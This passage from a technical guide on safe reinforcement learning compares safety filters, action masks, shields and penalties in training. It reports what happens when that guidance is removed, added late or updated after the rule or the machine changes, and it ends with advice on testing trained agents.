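At a weight of 1, the agent did best with the filter and very badly without it. Raising the weight to 10 lowered the return with the filter by about 3 points, but removing the filter then no longer reduced the return on average. However, the return had a standard deviation of 50 without the filter, compared with 14 with it. Agents at every weight also broke constraints without the filter, although higher weights led to fewer violations. An agent can therefore keep its return without having learned to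 obey the constraints reliably.

An agent that will run without a filter may not need one in training either, if crashes in the simulator are harmless. Hamilton and colleagues found that agents trained with only a violation penalty were consistently among the best in tests without a filter. When training has to be safe, they recommend a filter with an override penalty.

### Removing a mask

An agent trained with a mask can be even less prepared for losing it, because training never makes the scores of masked actions reflect the rule. In the earlier four-action example, removing the mask gives the two forbidden actions a combined probability of 71 per cent.

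Zabounidis and colleagues tested this in Craftax. They also trained some masked agents to predict which actions are valid, so that the predictions could later replace the true mask.

| Network | Masked: true mask | Masked: no true mask | Mask and prediction: true mask | Mask and prediction: own predictions | Never masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.4 | −0.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 | 26.9 |
| With memory | 38.3 | −0.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 36.7 |
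| With memory and attention | 45.6 | −0.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 | 43.9 |

In Craftax, each lost health point lowers the reward by 0.1, so an agent that loses nine health points and achieves nothing gets a return of −0.9.

The agents failed because the mask had made it unnecessary to learn when an action is valid. For example, a masked network can learn to choose "descend" whenever the mask allows it, without learning to recognise ladders. Zabounidis and colleagues measured the correlation between features in states where an action was valid and features in states where it was not. It was about 0.8 or higher in masked agents, but only about 0.4 in agents that also learned to predict validity.

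A small classifier for each action predicts whether that action is valid. The classifiers share layers with the policy, so training them changes the features available to the policy. In use, the program removes every action whose predicted probability of being valid is 50 per cent or less.

High accuracy alone is not enough. A classifier that always rejects "descend" would be right in almost every state, but the agent could never leave its floor. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to errors that would change the policy most. The weight for action $a$ is

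$$w_a(s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\left|\log \pi_{\text{true}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{pred}}(a \mid s)\right|,$$

where $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is the policy with the true mask and $\pi_{\text{pred}}$ the policy with the predicted one. With this weighting, the largest network scored 43.2 on its own predictions. With a standard method that concentrates on hard examples but ignores their effect on the policy, it scored 21.2.

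A predicted mask is not guaranteed to be correct. The classifiers were about 99 per cent accurate, but with 43 actions, that still means roughly one wrong prediction every two or three states. An invalid action in Craftax only wastes a step, but if a forbidden action could damage a machine, the builder would still need an exact check. The classifiers also learned from exact labels, and would probably be less accurate with noisy ones.

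Removing the mask had a much milder effect in Huang and Ontañón's resource-harvesting game. The return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. On the larger maps, these agents still earned far more than agents trained with penalties.

On the largest map, the agent wasted about 150 of 200 steps by selecting cells without a unit, but it still chose a usable unit far more often than random choice would. These mistakes did little harm because the opponent's units stood still and the agent could try again. In Craftax, hunger and monsters reduce the agent's health while it wastes steps. The harvesting mask also covered only part of each order, so the agent had learned the rest without help. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the two results, although no experiment has tested them separately.

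### Adding a filter to a finished agent

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested adding a filter only after training. An agent trained without a filter or penalty learned to fly the drone's full figure of eight, including the parts outside the limits, and earned a return of 222.1. When the filter was added, the agent kept pushing against the limits and its return fell to 200.2. An agent trained with the filter and an override penalty earned 214.1 under the same filter. Its motor commands also changed less than half as fast, which indicates less chattering.

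Training with a small violation penalty instead of a filter also reduced the loss. An agent trained this way earned a return of 210.3 once the filter was added, about 4 points from that of the agent trained inside the filter. These returns varied by about 14 to 17 points between tests, so the gap is weak evidence that one method is better. However, the agent trained with the penalty broke a constraint on 67 per cent of its training steps, while the filtered agent almost never did.

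The pattern was similar on a real drone, where the highest possible return was 375. With the filter on, the agent trained without guidance averaged 263.5 over five flights and the agent trained with the filter averaged 316.1. An agent trained with a violation penalty came close, at 311.7. Adding a filter late also had drawbacks in Wu and colleagues' robot games.

A late filter can still be necessary if the agent must work in conditions it did not train for. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that recommend diabetes treatment to patients who respond differently from those in training. Its shield predicts the effects of each action and lowers the scores of risky ones by a finite amount, so it acts as a soft constraint that makes those actions less likely without ruling them out. If the policy gives a risky action a 90 per cent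 probability and the shield lowers its score by 5, the agent still chooses it about 6 per cent of the time.

### When the rule or the machine changes

If the rule is in a separate constraint model, a builder can change it without retraining the agent. Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth, in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, propose keeping all such rules in an editable database that the agent consults at every step. A new rule such as "tool X requires a supervisor's approval" then takes effect at the next decision. They present no experiments, and they expect the agent may perform poorly until it has some further training.

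A stricter rule can block actions that the policy depends on, while a looser one allows actions that the agent has no experience with. If a mask blocked these actions during training, their scores are untrained, so the agent may choose them far too often or never. Either change therefore needs a performance test, even if the filter or mask guarantees that the agent obeys the new rule.

For machines with momentum, the builder also has to recompute the recoverable region. If a new rule caps a car's speed at 5 m/s while the car is travelling at 10 m/s, the car is already breaking the rule, and brakes that slow it by 5 m/s each second will take one second to bring it within the limit. A new limit should therefore come with a transition period or take effect while the car is standing still.

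Recomputing a filter from scratch can take too long for a running system. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) prepares for a family of possible rules in advance and adapts the filter once the actual rule is known. Its example is a robot that discovers new obstacles as it moves. This works only for rules the builder included in the family.

Limits can also change as a system learns about its surroundings. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the filter starts with wide bounds on unknown quantities and becomes less restrictive as measurements narrow those bounds. The agent observes the current bounds, so it can learn to act more boldly when the filter allows it. The risk that the bounds are wrong has a fixed cap in each episode. If the cap is 0.01 per cent, the chance that they are wrong at least once in 1,000 episodes is at most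 10 per cent.

Changing a rule that the agent learned from penalties requires new training, which can damage what it learned before. *SafeAdapt* (2026) first lists the safe actions in every state of the original task where some action is unsafe. It then computes a range of network weights that keeps the policy safe in those states and restricts further training to that range. This guarantees that the updated policy is at least as safe as before on the original task, but the guarantee does not cover a new rule.

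Sometimes the machine changes while the rule stays the same. For example, a heavier load or worn brakes can make a car's stopping distance longer than the old filter allows for.

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, studied such changes with a simulated vehicle among ten obstacles. An outdated filter failed to prevent collisions. Updating the filter stopped them, but it then intervened more often, and the agent needed further training to recover the lost reward. The builder should therefore update the filter first, then decide whether to retrain the agent. Stolz and colleagues base that decision on minimum values for measures such as the return and the share of episodes in which the vehicle reaches its goal.

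### Testing the trained agent

A useful test covers several training runs and compares all agents from the same starting states. Hamilton and colleagues used ten runs per setting and tested each final policy 100 times. When they tried to reproduce earlier studies, they found that some had given the guided agents easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Almost all the reported improvements disappeared once they corrected for these differences. If a violation could cause harm, tests without guidance should run in a simulator.

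A separate check of the written rule should count violations during training, because the reward and the filter may contain the same mistake. With a hard filter, every violation needs an explanation. If the filter had accepted the preceding actions, the region it treats as safe is probably too wide or its model is wrong. If it was already overriding the agent, it may have acted too late or had too weak a fallback. Even after 1,000 independent episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

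**Override rate over time.** If overrides become rarer while the return rises, the agent is learning to work within the rule. If the return falls as well, the agent may be avoiding overrides by giving up on the task. A rate that stays high can mean the region is too narrow, action aliasing has stopped the policy from improving, or the agent has no reason to avoid overrides. In one pendulum test in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the filter intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps, and the system behaved much like its standard controller. A good return under those conditions is weak evidence of what the agent has learned. A sudden rise in overrides after training suggests that the machine or its surroundings have changed.

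**Return with and without guidance.** The builder should run the same policy both ways and record violations as well as return.

| Result without guidance | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Same return, no violations | The agent has learned the rule for the tested situations | Keep the guidance anyway if a violation is intolerable |
| Same return, more violations | The agent can do the task but has not learned the rule reliably | Keep the guidance |
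| Much lower return | The agent depends on the guidance | Keep it, or retrain with a larger override penalty or validity prediction |
| Higher return, more violations | The agent gains by breaking the rule | Keep the guidance and train the agent with it |
| Higher return, no violations | The guidance blocks useful safe actions | Check whether the permitted region is too narrow |

Ordinary episodes may rarely come close to the limits, so some tests should start near them. The builder should record the distance to the limit, the size of each correction and how quickly the commands change. An agent that slows down before the filter acts has learned to anticipate the limit. One that keeps pushing against the limit is relying on the filter. Rapid switching between the agent's proposals and the filter's corrections indicates chattering. An agent that stays far from the limit even when the best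 route runs along it has become too cautious, perhaps because the penalty is too large.

After any change to the rule, the filter or the machine, the builder should repeat these tests before training the agent further. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest measuring success and violations immediately after a change, then tracking how performance recovers with limited extra training. If violations appear immediately under a hard filter, the fault is in the filter or its model, and retraining the agent won't fix it. If only the return has dropped, the recovery curve shows how much extra training the change requires.
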